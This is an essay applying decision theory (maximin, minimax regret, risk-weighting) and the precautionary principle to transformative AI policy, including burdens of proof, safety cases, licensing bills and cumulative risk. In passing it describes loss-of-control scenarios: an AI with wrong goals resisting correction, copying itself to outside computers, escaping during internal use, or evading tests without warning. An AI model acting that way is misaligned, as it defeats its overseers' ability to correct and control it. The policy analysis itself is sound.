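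The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a similar disagreement about a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake would recover anyway, or might fail. The chemical harms animals that drink the water (−5), but the death of the lake would be worse (−12). The worst outcome is −17 with treatment and −12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. Minimax regret favours treatment, because the regret is 7 if the lake dies when treatment would have saved it, but 5 if treatment is unnecessary or fails. Hansson thinks maximin gives the truly precautionary answer because precaution means avoiding the worst. Others, including Chisholm and Clarke, prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

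One drawback of minimax regret is that adding an option it would never select can change which option it does select. Suppose someone adds to Hansson's case a second chemical that would slightly improve a lake already recovering (3) but do great damage otherwise (−20). Its largest regret is 15, too high for the rule to select it. But using iron acetate on a recovering lake now falls 8 short of the best option, so the rule switches to doing nothing. A lobby group could exploit this by proposing a policy that it doesn't expect a government to adopt.

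A simpler fault of maximin is that it selects an option yielding 7 or 6 over one yielding 15 or 5, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Maximin's defenders therefore recommend it only in special circumstances.

### When maximin might be reasonable

The philosopher John Rawls used maximin in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for principles of justice that people would choose without knowing their own place in society. He called it an "unusual rule" and thought it suited only certain kinds of decision. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner turned Rawls's reasoning into a principle for environmental policy. In one of Gardiner's examples, which Sunstein retells, you choose between two gambles. In the first you either receive $100 or get shot, and in the second you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, the second looks much more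 sensible.

Gardiner would use maximin only when reliable probabilities are unavailable, the decision-makers care little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and all the outcomes considered are realistic.

Transformative AI comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Some economists, following Leonard Savage and Milton Friedman, would say that nothing ever meets it, because people's choices always imply probabilities. Sunstein replies that his two Labradors' choices also imply probabilities, but that this does not make those probabilities worth acting on. He gives the same reply to the common complaint that maximin assumes infinite risk aversion. Accepting any sacrifice to avoid a one-in-a-million disaster would be absurd, but someone facing true uncertainty does not know that the chance is one in a million.

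Sunstein also thinks complete uncertainty is rare in regulation. If officials could defend a probability between 1% and 5% for state B, they would not need maximin, because the expected value rule favours proceeding throughout that range. Forecasts for AI differ too much, and are too poorly grounded, to justify such a narrow range.

The condition about gains is much harder to meet. Gardiner argued that climate policy met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. But AI might bring what Rowell, in *Regulating Best-Case Scenarios*, calls "miracles", such as a cure for cancer. Wealth and health should be treated separately because, in Jones's model with *γ* at 2, longer lives justified far more risk than even infinite wealth. A rich country could plausibly care little about extra consumption, but it could hardly dismiss decades of extra life. Poor countries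 have a great deal to gain from both.

Whether maximin applies depends largely on what the official counts as a forgone gain. On a strict reading it should not apply, because staging guarantees only 40 points and a score of 100 is far better than that. But staging still scores 90 points in A, 10 fewer than proceeding, and it scores 30 fewer in C. That is a moderate sacrifice for avoiding the loss of civilisation in B, though the sacrifice is greater for people who would die before the cures arrived.

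Aldred offers another reading, in which some outcomes are so bad that no gain can make up for them. Extinction is an obvious candidate. This reading would satisfy the condition no matter how valuable the cures were, but it would also rule out accepting any realistic chance of extinction for the sake of anything else, and few people live or govern that way.

Proceeding and stopping, the alternatives to staging, can both end in the loss of civilisation, which is clearly unacceptable. But Rawls also required the guaranteed minimum to be acceptable, and a score of 40 represents serious and lasting damage, which is acceptable only by comparison with extinction.

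The guarantee is also questionable. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, object that Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options, whereas a real government is not the only decision-maker and does not have two well-defined options. A country with strict climate rules may drive polluting industries abroad, and voters may replace the government that passed them. Similarly, if one country builds AI in stages while another builds it as fast as it can, both may end up with the outcome of proceeding, which is 0 in state B.

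Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic prevents maximin from responding to every imaginable disaster, but it also reintroduces probability because, as Sunstein points out, nobody can dismiss an outcome as unrealistic without judging it very unlikely. That judgment can change which option maximin selects. If an official dismissed state C, stopping would have a worst score of 60 and would replace staging as the maximin choice.

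Judgments about where to use maximin also go out of date, as Sunstein notes of nuclear power and genetically modified crops, both once standard examples. In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster applied the rule to nuclear power and dismissed sun, wind and water as "interesting side options". Sunstein asks what unstated probability lay behind that remark. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's principle captures people's intuitions even about standard environmental cases.

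### Sunstein's objections and exceptions

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being. He explains in a later essay that if eliminating an unknown chance of catastrophe costs almost nothing, everyone would do it, so maximin adds nothing to common sense. When eliminating it is expensive, officials following the rule would have to do so however large the losses. For example, preventing the worst case in every pandemic could mean keeping people at home indefinitely.

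The problem grows when there are many dangers. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or even 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser but still very serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. It can eliminate each one at a high cost. Maximin requires the society to deal with the catastrophes, but paying to eliminate even one might leave it with nothing for the lesser hazards that will almost certainly happen. A government worried about AI also has to consider engineered pandemics and nuclear war within the same budget.

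Sunstein nevertheless finds maximin attractive under any of four conditions:

- The worst cases are very bad and fairly likely.
- They are very unlikely, but so bad that preventing them is worthwhile even in terms of expected value.
- The probabilities have fat tails, so that extreme outcomes are more likely than usual.
- Officials can't assign probabilities at all.

When the worst cases are likely enough or bad enough to justify the expense of preventing them, cost-benefit analysis already recommends doing so, and maximin is at most a shortcut. Maximin adds something mainly when the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein warns that even then, and also when tails are fat, maximin is hard to defend if safety requires giving up very large gains. He calls miracles a possible "mirror image" of worst-case scenarios, so not knowing the probabilities is not automatically a reason to consider only the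 worst cases.

Sunstein's own test requires rough scores but no probabilities. Officials should ask how much worse the worst case is than other bad outcomes, and how much they would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring $2 billion a year in net benefits or cost $10 million. Maximin rules it out, but Sunstein would allow it if $10 million is a tolerable loss. In the decision table, his test favours staging over proceeding because staging raises the worst score from 0 to 40 and lowers the other scores by 10 and 30. Maximin also favours staging, but the two would disagree if staging gave up most of the benefits.

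People seem to reason similarly about fairness. When Frohlich and Oppenheimer asked people to choose a rule for distributing goods, most preferred to maximise the average while ensuring that nobody fell below a decent minimum. Sunstein suggests that a sensible society would treat risks the same way. In the table, any minimum above 0 and up to 40 leaves only staging, but a minimum of 50 rules out every policy.

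*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) had proposed the less demanding principle that governments should take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophe is possible. Sunstein's reasons were that people sometimes underestimate the expected value of catastrophic losses, that politicians delay without justification when a precaution costs money now and brings benefits only in the distant future, and that sometimes nobody knows the probabilities.

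Someone who accepts the expected value rule can agree with the points about people and politicians, because both describe mistakes in applying it. They are good reasons to be suspicious of a ministry whose calculations always favour inaction. But the principle does not specify how much to spend or how much benefit to give up. With AI, politicians' incentives can also lead to either too little caution or too much. A minister who approves a dangerous system may enjoy the economic growth before the next election, and may never have to answer for the lives that a banned system would have saved.

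### Two reasons to give more weight to bad outcomes

In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak distinguishes ambiguity-aversion, which is caution because the probabilities are unknown, from risk-avoidance, which is caution that would remain even if they were known. Either attitude can explain why an official who doesn't look only at the worst case might still reject the policy with the highest expected value.

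If state B in the decision table has a 20% chance and state C has a 10% chance, the expected values are 79 for proceeding, 77 for staging and 54 for stopping, so the expected value rule narrowly favours proceeding.

Now suppose the official knows only that the chance of B lies between 5% and 35%. The expected value of proceeding ranges from 94 down to 64, and that of staging from 84.5 down to 69.5. A completely ambiguity-averse official compares the lowest figures and chooses staging. One who is less pessimistic can use a method called α-maximin, which Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defines as

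*α* × (highest expected value) + (1 − *α*) × (lowest expected value)

*α* runs from 0 (full pessimism) to 1 (full optimism). Proceeding is worth 64 + 30*α* and staging is worth 69.5 + 15*α*, so the official prefers staging when *α* is below about 0.37.

A risk-avoidant official can prefer staging even when everyone agrees that the chance of B is exactly 20%. In Buchak's method, the official builds up the value of a policy from its worst outcome and gives each further improvement less weight than its probability. One possible weight is the square of the probability. Proceeding has an 80% chance of scoring at least 90 and a 70% chance of scoring the full 100. Its risk-weighted value is therefore

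0 + 0.8² × 90 + 0.7² × 10 = 62.5

Staging guarantees at least 40, with an 80% chance of 20 more and a 70% chance of another 30 beyond that:

40 + 0.8² × 20 + 0.7² × 30 = 67.5

| Policy | Expected value if B is 20% likely | Lowest expected value if B is 5–35% likely | Risk-weighted value if B is 20% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 79 | 64 | 62.5 |
| Proceed in stages | 77 | 69.5 | 67.5 |
| Stop | 54 | 54 | 48.6 |

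The two attitudes would lead to different choices if forecasting improved. If researchers established that the chance of B was 20%, an official who had chosen staging only because of ambiguity would switch to proceeding, while a risk-avoidant official would still choose staging. Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is the better foundation for precaution, because it identifies the ethical facts that should matter to people who favour precaution. This seems right for extinction, because most people who fear a 20% chance of it would not feel much better on learning that the figure was exact.

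The effects of ambiguity-aversion are also less predictable than they might seem. The example set the chance of C at 10%, but nobody knows that chance either. An official who assumes the worst about uncontrollable AI when judging whether to build it should also assume the worst about pandemics and wars when judging a ban. If the chance of C could be as high as 40%, the lowest expected value of stopping falls from 54 to 36.

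### When every policy could end in extinction

Staging wins under maximin because the table assumes developers will notice trouble in time. A more realistic table would split state B according to whether a dangerous AI gives any warning.

| Policy | A: controllable | B1: uncontrollable, with warning | B2: uncontrollable, without warning | C: another catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 100 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
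| Proceed in stages | 90 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Stop | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |

Every policy now has a worst score of 0, so maximin can't distinguish between them. A rule meant to prevent catastrophe becomes useless when catastrophe is possible whatever the government does. Critics of the precautionary principle similarly complain that it forbids every option. Minimax regret does little better. It rules out stopping, which now has a largest regret of 90, but can't choose between proceeding and staging, which both have a largest regret of 60.

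Considering the best outcomes as well can break the tie. The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed scoring each option by a weighted average of its best and worst cases. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts that he was mainly interested in the whole class of rules that depend only on those two extremes. With a weight of *α* on the best case, the policies score 100*α*, 90*α* and 60*α*. Proceeding wins whenever *α* is above zero, so a cautious rule with even a little optimism added favours the most reckless policy.

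Comparing the second-worst outcomes seems more in keeping with maximin. These are 0 for proceeding, 40 for staging and 60 for stopping, so stopping wins. But the result depends on how the analyst draws the table. If the analyst splits the column for C into separate columns for a pandemic and a nuclear war, stopping scores 0 in both. Its second-worst score is then 0, so staging wins, even though nothing about the world has changed. The method in effect counts columns, which is a crude way of estimating probability.

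A better method is to compare the probability of the worst outcome under each option. If B1, B2 and C have probabilities *b*₁, *b*₂ and *c*, the chance of losing civilisation is *b*₁ + *b*₂ under proceeding, *b*₂ under staging and *c* under stopping. Staging is therefore safer than proceeding if there is any chance of a useful warning, and nobody has to estimate that chance. To choose between staging and stopping, the official must judge whether an AI that evades every test is more or less likely than a catastrophe that only AI could have prevented. The official only has to rank the two probabilities, but even a ranking is hard to justify when neither event has happened before.

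In this table, minimising the chance of the worst outcome amounts to following Bostrom's maxipok, and it can mean sacrificing a great deal of expected value. Suppose *b*₁ is 10%, *b*₂ is 5% and *c* is 4%. An official following the rule chooses stopping, because 4% is less than 5%. But stopping has an expected value of 57.6 and staging has 79.3, so the official gives up more than a quarter of the expected value to reduce the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Someone who thinks this is worthwhile probably considers extinction much worse than the table implies, and should change the scores.

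Risk-weighting also breaks ties, but it considers more than the worst outcome. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, imagines that unrestricted emissions bring future people a 5% chance of disaster (−10,000) and otherwise a benefit of 500. Limiting emissions reduces the chance of disaster to 1% but removes the benefit. Maximin ranks the two policies equally, because −10,000 is the worst outcome of both. The expected value rule favours unrestricted emissions, at −25 against −100. If a risk-weighted rule raises the probability of avoiding disaster to the power of 2.5, it favours limiting emissions, at about −248 against −764.

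This method requires probabilities and a choice of how cautious to be, and that choice can determine the result. With the same probabilities from the AI table (10%, 5% and 4%), squaring puts proceeding ahead of staging, at 71.6 to 70.2. A power of 2.5 puts staging narrowly ahead, at 66.2 to 65.9.

Buchak argues for the more cautious setting. She thinks people deciding for others whose attitudes to risk they don't know should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude that is still reasonable. For example, a driver who discovers that the back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing them, but not to fix them and arrive late. Buchak tentatively suggests that caring roughly five times as much about the worse half of outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution, and maximin is far more cautious than that.

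The comparison with a late driver is less convincing for AI, because a delay could lead to deaths. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy might be wonderful for people alive now and terrible for those who come later. In her climate example, future people exist and suffer from the choice, so they could reasonably complain about it, but if AI destroyed humanity, they would never be born. Someone with a person-affecting view could therefore reject her argument for protecting them but still accept it for the people an AI catastrophe would kill.

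All these comparisons treat extinction as the worst possible outcome. Some people think a long and miserable future would be worse, a possibility that readers of *Longtermism risk and extinction* discuss in connection with AI strategy. If such a future scored −50, maximin would rank a policy that made extinction certain above one with a tiny chance of permanent misery. An official could avoid this conclusion only by weighing the probability of misery or dismissing it as unrealistic, and either choice requires the kind of estimate that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

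## The precautionary principle: trigger, burden of proof and scope

Governments rarely write maximin into law, but many have adopted the precautionary principle. This is a family of rules under which a serious enough possible harm justifies or requires protective action before there is proof. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle is partly a reaction to cases such as asbestos, where regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease until it was too late to prevent severe damage. West Germany based its environmental policy on a forerunner of the principle in the 1970s. By 2003, versions of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents, according to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*.

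### Harm, knowledge and remedy

Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, divides the principle into three parts. The damage condition specifies the harm to avoid, the epistemic condition sets how much evidence of the threat is needed, and the remedy is the action to take when both are met. For AI, the harm might be the loss of civilisation, the evidence might be a test in which a model copies itself to outside computers, and the remedy might be a halt to training larger models.

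Changing any of these parts produces a different rule. Hopster cites Hartzell-Nichols, who counts any outcome in which millions of people could suffer severely as a catastrophe. Under that damage condition, officials might have to take precautions against AI that caused mass unemployment, long before it threatened anyone's survival.

There must also be some reason to think the remedy would reduce the harm, which is not obvious if one country halts AI development while others carry on. Hopster adds a rule of proportionality from the philosopher Daniel Steel, under which precautions should match the severity and plausibility of the threat, have as few side effects as possible, and not be worse than the threat itself.

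### The Rio and Wingspread wordings

The best-known version of the principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage" to the environment. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote a stronger version at Wingspread in Wisconsin. Their version calls for precautionary measures against any threat of harm to health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. Whoever proposes the activity has to prove that it is safe, rather than the public having to prove that it is dangerous.

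The Rio wording rules out only one excuse for inaction. If it applied to AI, a government could not refuse to regulate because nobody had proved AI dangerous, but it could still refuse because regulation would cost too much. The Wingspread wording would require precautions against much smaller harms and make AI companies prove that their systems were safe. It would also require an open and democratic process and an examination of all the alternatives, including doing nothing. Sunstein leaves out these last two requirements when he quotes it, though they partly answer his criticism that the principle ignores the dangers of regulation.

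The United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature is stricter in one respect. When people do not fully understand the potential adverse effects of activities, "the activities should not proceed". Nobody fully understands the potential effects of advanced AI, so applying this rule would stop its development.

### What counts as a realistic possibility

Supporters of the principle agree that it should apply only to threats with some credible scientific basis. Hopster calls this the *de minimis* requirement, after the legal maxim that courts do not concern themselves with trifles. Threats that pass this test are subject to inverse linkage, which means that the worse the possible harm, the less evidence officials need before taking precautions. Without the initial test, anyone could stop a project by describing a terrible enough consequence. For example, the principle does not apply to the fear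 that 5G phone networks damage health, because that fear has no credible scientific basis, even though the damage would be enormous if it were correct.

Hopster accepts that the boundary is vague, with clear cases on either side. Loss of control over AI seems a realistic possibility. Specialists can examine the proposed mechanism, in which a system has the wrong goals and resists correction. The median researcher surveyed in 2023 put the chance of extinction or a similar disaster at 5%. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, judges plausibility by criteria such as coherence, analogy and precedent, and does not require a probability. By these criteria, the AI threat is coherent but poorly supported by precedent.

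Officials should apply the same test to the dangers of stopping. An engineered pandemic is also a realistic possibility, but the claim that only advanced AI could prevent it needs its own evidence.

The precautionary principle is harder to apply when officials doubt the evidence itself. Suppose an argument gives AI a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, and an official is 20% confident that the argument is sound. Hopster would multiply the two figures to get 2%, and ask whether that is enough to take the threat seriously. Carter and Peterson object that greater uncertainty should make people more cautious. Hopster replies that their intuition comes from cases where the outcome could be worse than predicted, such as the North Sea rising by more than the metre scientists forecast. If the predicted outcome is already the worst realistic one, weaker evidence gives people less reason to take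 precautions.

This reply is right about extinction, but multiplying the two figures assumes there is no danger if the argument fails. AI might still destroy civilisation in a way the argument doesn't cover. If the official puts the chance of that at 1% when the argument fails, the total is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%.

Hopster recommends the precautionary principle only when the probabilities are unclear. When they are known, cost-benefit analysis is more precise and also justifies preventing sufficiently grave risks. When they are unclear, analysts who want a precise answer have to leave out the possible catastrophe or invent a figure for it. Under the principle, the debate is instead about how serious the harm would be and whether the evidence is good enough to act on.

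### Who has to prove what

The Statement on Superintelligence, which opened for signature in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI vastly more capable than humans until scientists broadly agree that this will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the political strategist Steve Bannon among the supporters.

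The statement puts a very heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to build superintelligence. Scientists would find it hard to reach consensus about a system nobody has built, especially when experts disagree widely about the danger. A determined minority of scientists could keep the ban in force for decades. The public could also reject a system that every scientist considered safe.

The signatories described how the ban could end, but a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would make it permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Evidence of safety could not then end the ban unless Congress changed the law.

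Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require developers to get approval for individual models. Schiff announced the bill on 3 December 2026 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe it as a full licensing regime for advanced models, with independent organisations verifying their safety. Under a rival proposal, the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before internal use and before release. The earlier testing is important because an uncontrollable model could escape during internal use.

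Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that vetting should be compulsory because the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology. These examples involve different burdens of proof. A drug company must convince the Food and Drug Administration that a new medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and regulators usually step in only if they find a problem later.

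Developers could not meet such a burden by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a million uses, engineers need about three million independent uses without a failure. Nobody can run that many trials when the failure being tested for is the end of civilisation.

Other industries use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, identify four arguments that AI developers could make: that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the AI is trustworthy even though it could cause one, and that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from inability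 is probably the easiest to check, but it no longer holds once the AI is powerful enough.

If an assumption in a safety case is wrong, the real risk may be much higher than the case estimates. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and the regulator is 95% confident that the argument is sound. If the risk is 5% when the argument is wrong, the total risk is 0.95 × 0.01% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.26%. This is 26 times the developer's figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance that the argument is wrong.

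Writing a safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but an official review found that the people responsible had assumed the plane was safe because Nimrods had flown for decades. An AI company has a financial reason to make similar assumptions, so regulators should pay independent experts to look for mistakes in its safety case.

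OpenAI proposed a much lighter burden in June 2026. Developers would have to submit their models to the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) before release, but CAISI could not block a release, and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. Third Way puts CAISI's budget at $15 million, too little to assess models systematically. Under OpenAI's plan, a shortage of evaluators would allow developers to release models before their evaluations were finished, whereas under a licensing law it would delay the releases.

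In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed the proactionary principle, which starts from the value of people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict a technology. They must justify the restriction using the best available science rather than popular fears. They must also count the benefits people would lose, treat natural dangers as seriously as technological ones, and give proven threats priority over hypothetical ones. Restrictions should be proportionate to the probability and size of the harm, and officials should plan to reconsider them.

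There is a good case for More's approach to most technologies. Nobody can prove that an invention is harmless, so putting a strict burden of proof on inventors can amount to a ban. People also learn about a technology's dangers and benefits by using it. Regulators may be too cautious because the victims of a bad drug can blame them, whereas people who die waiting for a good one seldom know it was delayed. More's principle would still allow strict regulation of AI if officials could show a catastrophe was likely enough.

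Giving priority to proven threats is hard to defend when the threat is extinction, because nobody would survive the experience that proved it. Regulators would also struggle to prove danger because developers hold most of the evidence. If a developer can go ahead until somebody proves danger, it has a reason not to examine its models too closely. Requiring it to prove safety would give it a reason to investigate them thoroughly.

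| Proposal | Who has to do what | Result if the evidence is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill | Nobody can lift the ban by proving safety | Superintelligence remains illegal |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Supporters must win scientific consensus and public support | Superintelligence remains illegal |
| MONITOR Act | The developer must obtain approval | The model stays unreleased |
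| OpenAI's plan | CAISI must evaluate the model before a deadline | The developer may release the model |
| Proactionary principle | Whoever wants a restriction must justify it | Development continues |

### Whether international law already requires precaution

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction. They start from the right to life, which the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to protect against foreseeable threats. They use the precautionary principle to interpret this duty, so that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction. Many experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, so on this view the duty applies.

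The right to life is well established, though China, one of the main developers of AI, has signed but not ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects it. The role of precaution is more open to dispute. Sunstein noted in 2003 that some lawyers considered the precautionary principle binding customary law and others did not. The American official John Graham had recently called the idea of a universal precautionary principle mythical, "like a unicorn". The principle has more legal support in Europe, where a court treated it in 2002 as a general principle of European law.

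Even if the argument succeeds, it does not determine which policy a state should adopt, because people who might die in a pandemic during a ban on AI also have a right to life.

### The objection that the principle forbids everything

Sunstein argues that the strong version of the precautionary principle gives no guidance because it forbids every option. It prohibits creating risks to health or the environment, but strict regulation, inaction and everything in between can all create such risks. In the decision table, it forbids proceeding because the AI might be uncontrollable (state B), and stopping because another catastrophe might occur that AI would have prevented (state C). It also forbids building in stages because that would cause serious and lasting damage in state B.

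According to Sunstein, people find the principle useful because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, and many assume that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, pay too little attention to probability, and miss the side effects of regulation. These habits can also work against a ban on AI, since someone who has used chatbots for years without harm may find it hard to take extinction seriously.

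The objection does not affect the Rio wording, which forbids using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay but does not forbid taking risks. Supporters of stronger versions can avoid the objection by applying the principle only to more severe damage. If only the loss of civilisation counts, staging is the one policy in the table that the principle allows. But this fails if a dangerous AI might give no warning, because staging could then end in extinction too.

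Steel's rule of proportionality is a better reply. It would require officials to reject precautions that are worse than the danger they prevent, but not every policy that carries a risk. This makes the principle usable, but officials must then compare the danger of building AI with the danger of stopping, so they need at least a rough idea of how likely each one is.

The philosopher Neil Manson made a related objection in 2002 to versions of the principle that apply to any possible catastrophe, however unlikely. Cutting carbon emissions might cause an economic depression, which might cause political instability, which might lead to nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require emissions cuts, it is also enough to forbid them. Manson compared this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the reward might be infinite. The wager fails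 if another god might punish them for the same belief.

The *de minimis* requirement excludes Manson's chain of events if it is too far-fetched, but some dangers of restricting AI are more realistic. To enforce a worldwide ban, one nuclear power might threaten to bomb another's data centres. A war that began this way is at least as easy to imagine as many of the ways AI could escape control, and an official who takes precautions against one has to consider the other.

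### The objection that the principle is incoherent

In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson turned several versions of the principle into precise rules and showed that they contradict other plausible conditions on rational choice. Under one rule, people should choose whichever option is less likely to end in catastrophe, and be indifferent if the likelihoods are equal. This rule conflicts with covariance, the condition that a bad outcome should be as unlikely as possible, other things being equal.

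Suppose policies X and Y each carry a 5% chance of catastrophe. X has a 4% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of permanent tyranny, and Y has the reverse. If extinction is worse, covariance requires choosing Y, but Peterson's precautionary rule requires indifference. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves that these two conditions are inconsistent even without Peterson's further assumptions about dominance and a complete ranking of options. Supporters of precaution can avoid the inconsistency fairly easily by dropping the indifference requirement and using other considerations to break ties.

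A weaker version of the principle has a deeper problem. It requires people to reject the more dangerous of two options, but only when the possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and one option is sufficiently more likely than the other to end in catastrophe. Peterson showed that this rule conflicts with conditions including an Archimedean condition, under which a large enough change in the chance of catastrophe can make up for a change in the chances of ordinary outcomes.

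Suppose one AI policy has a 2% chance of catastrophe, and another has a 4% chance but is much more likely to bring great benefits. If the difference between 2% and 4% is large enough for the precautionary rule to apply, no benefit can justify the more dangerous policy. Someone who accepts trade-offs will think that large enough benefits can sometimes justify the extra risk.

Boyer-Kassem's *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) objected that the Archimedean condition assumes people can compare catastrophes with ordinary gains. Steel objected that nobody could say, without being arbitrary, which change would exactly balance another. Stewart shows that the contradiction remains without these assumptions, and even when people can't compare some of the probabilities. The contradiction requires only one pair of options with the same possible outcomes, where one option is sufficiently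 more likely to cause catastrophe but is still acceptable.

Put this way, the result is less damaging than the word "incoherent" suggests. Supporters of precaution cannot consistently believe both that such an increase in the chance of catastrophe is never acceptable and that it sometimes is, so they have to choose. Never accepting it has some appeal if "catastrophe" means extinction, but much less if it includes lesser disasters. The Rio wording avoids the contradiction because it requires only cost-effective precautions, which leaves room for trade-offs.

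Stewart suggests using expected value and precaution in two steps. Officials first keep every policy that has the highest expected value under at least one probability estimate that the evidence allows. From these, they choose the policy whose lowest expected value across those estimates is highest. In the earlier example, where C has a 10% chance and B has a chance between 5% and 35%, proceeding and staging are each best for some probabilities of B, so officials keep both. They then choose staging because its lowest expected value is higher (69.5 against 64).

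Bartha and colleagues reverse the order, putting avoiding catastrophe before expected value. In the earlier case, there is a 10% chance of an uncontrollable AI that gives a warning, a 5% chance of one that gives none, and a 4% chance of C. If everyone agrees on these figures, Stewart's method selects proceeding, which has the highest expected value (84.6) but a 15% chance of losing civilisation. Avoiding catastrophe first selects stopping, which lowers that chance to 4% and the expected value to 57.6.

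### How many small risks can escape the trigger

Officials also have to decide which set of actions to judge together. Thoma (2022) observes in *Time for caution* that risks large enough to trigger precaution typically build up over time, so a precautionary principle has to constrain a whole series of decisions. Kate Vredenburgh applies this argument to AI in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*.

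Suppose the principle applies to any decision with at least a 1% chance of catastrophe, and each new AI model brings an independent risk of 0.1%. An official who judges each release separately will approve every one. But the probability that at least one of 100 releases ends in catastrophe is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

An official who judges the series as a whole would therefore stop it. Vredenburgh notes that looking for a policy that is right at either scale does not help, because the two scales give opposite answers. Judging by the response to climate change, she expects politicians to think short-term and not to choose a scale that would lead to a ban.

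The problem arises because the principle gives no weight to a risk just below the trigger. The expected value rule largely avoids this problem. If civilisation is worth 100 points, a 0.1% chance of losing it is an expected loss of 0.1 points. A release that brings only 0.05 points of benefit is not worth this risk, whether officials consider it alone or as one of a hundred. The precautionary principle would allow it every time, because its risk is below the 1% trigger.

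The severity of the harm can build up too. Vredenburgh draws on Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive risks, which involve an abrupt catastrophe, and accumulative risks, in which many AI systems gradually weaken society until a shock causes it to collapse. She compares this gradual weakening to banks reducing their cash reserves over decades. Banks that ran short could borrow from one another, so failures did not lead to stricter rules until the whole system had become fragile. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests to see how banks would cope with sudden shocks. Vredenburgh thinks governments need similar ways to measure how vulnerable society is to AI.

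Some philosophers think a serious accident is more likely than careful reflection to persuade governments to ban dangerous AI. Vredenburgh objects that a regulator who deliberately kept safety rules weak in the hope of such an accident would be using the victims as a means to an end. The accident would also have to be severe enough to bring about a ban without destroying civilisation. Accumulative risks might never produce such an accident.

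One solution is to limit the total risk from all releases, but officials may struggle to keep to the limit. If it were 1%, they could approve ten models at 0.1% each but would have to refuse the eleventh. Yet if the first ten have caused no harm, the eleventh adds no more risk than the first did, so refusing it can seem arbitrary. Officials who ignore past risks will start counting again after every success, and could then approve all 100. If the limit is vague, one more release never seems to cross it. Thoma warns that the temptation to ignore past risks, together with vague thresholds, can lead to procrastination even under a principle that covers a series of decisions.

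Officials would also have to know how the risks are related. If a single hidden flaw is present in either all 100 models or none, the total risk could be close to 0.1% rather than 9.5%. If the models become more dangerous by interacting, it could exceed 9.5%. Companies that share a limit have a reason to release their models before rivals use it up, while separate limits allow the total risk to grow with the number of companies. A fixed limit could also block a later model that would make civilisation safer, for instance by helping to stop pandemics, unless officials subtracted the risks each model removes.

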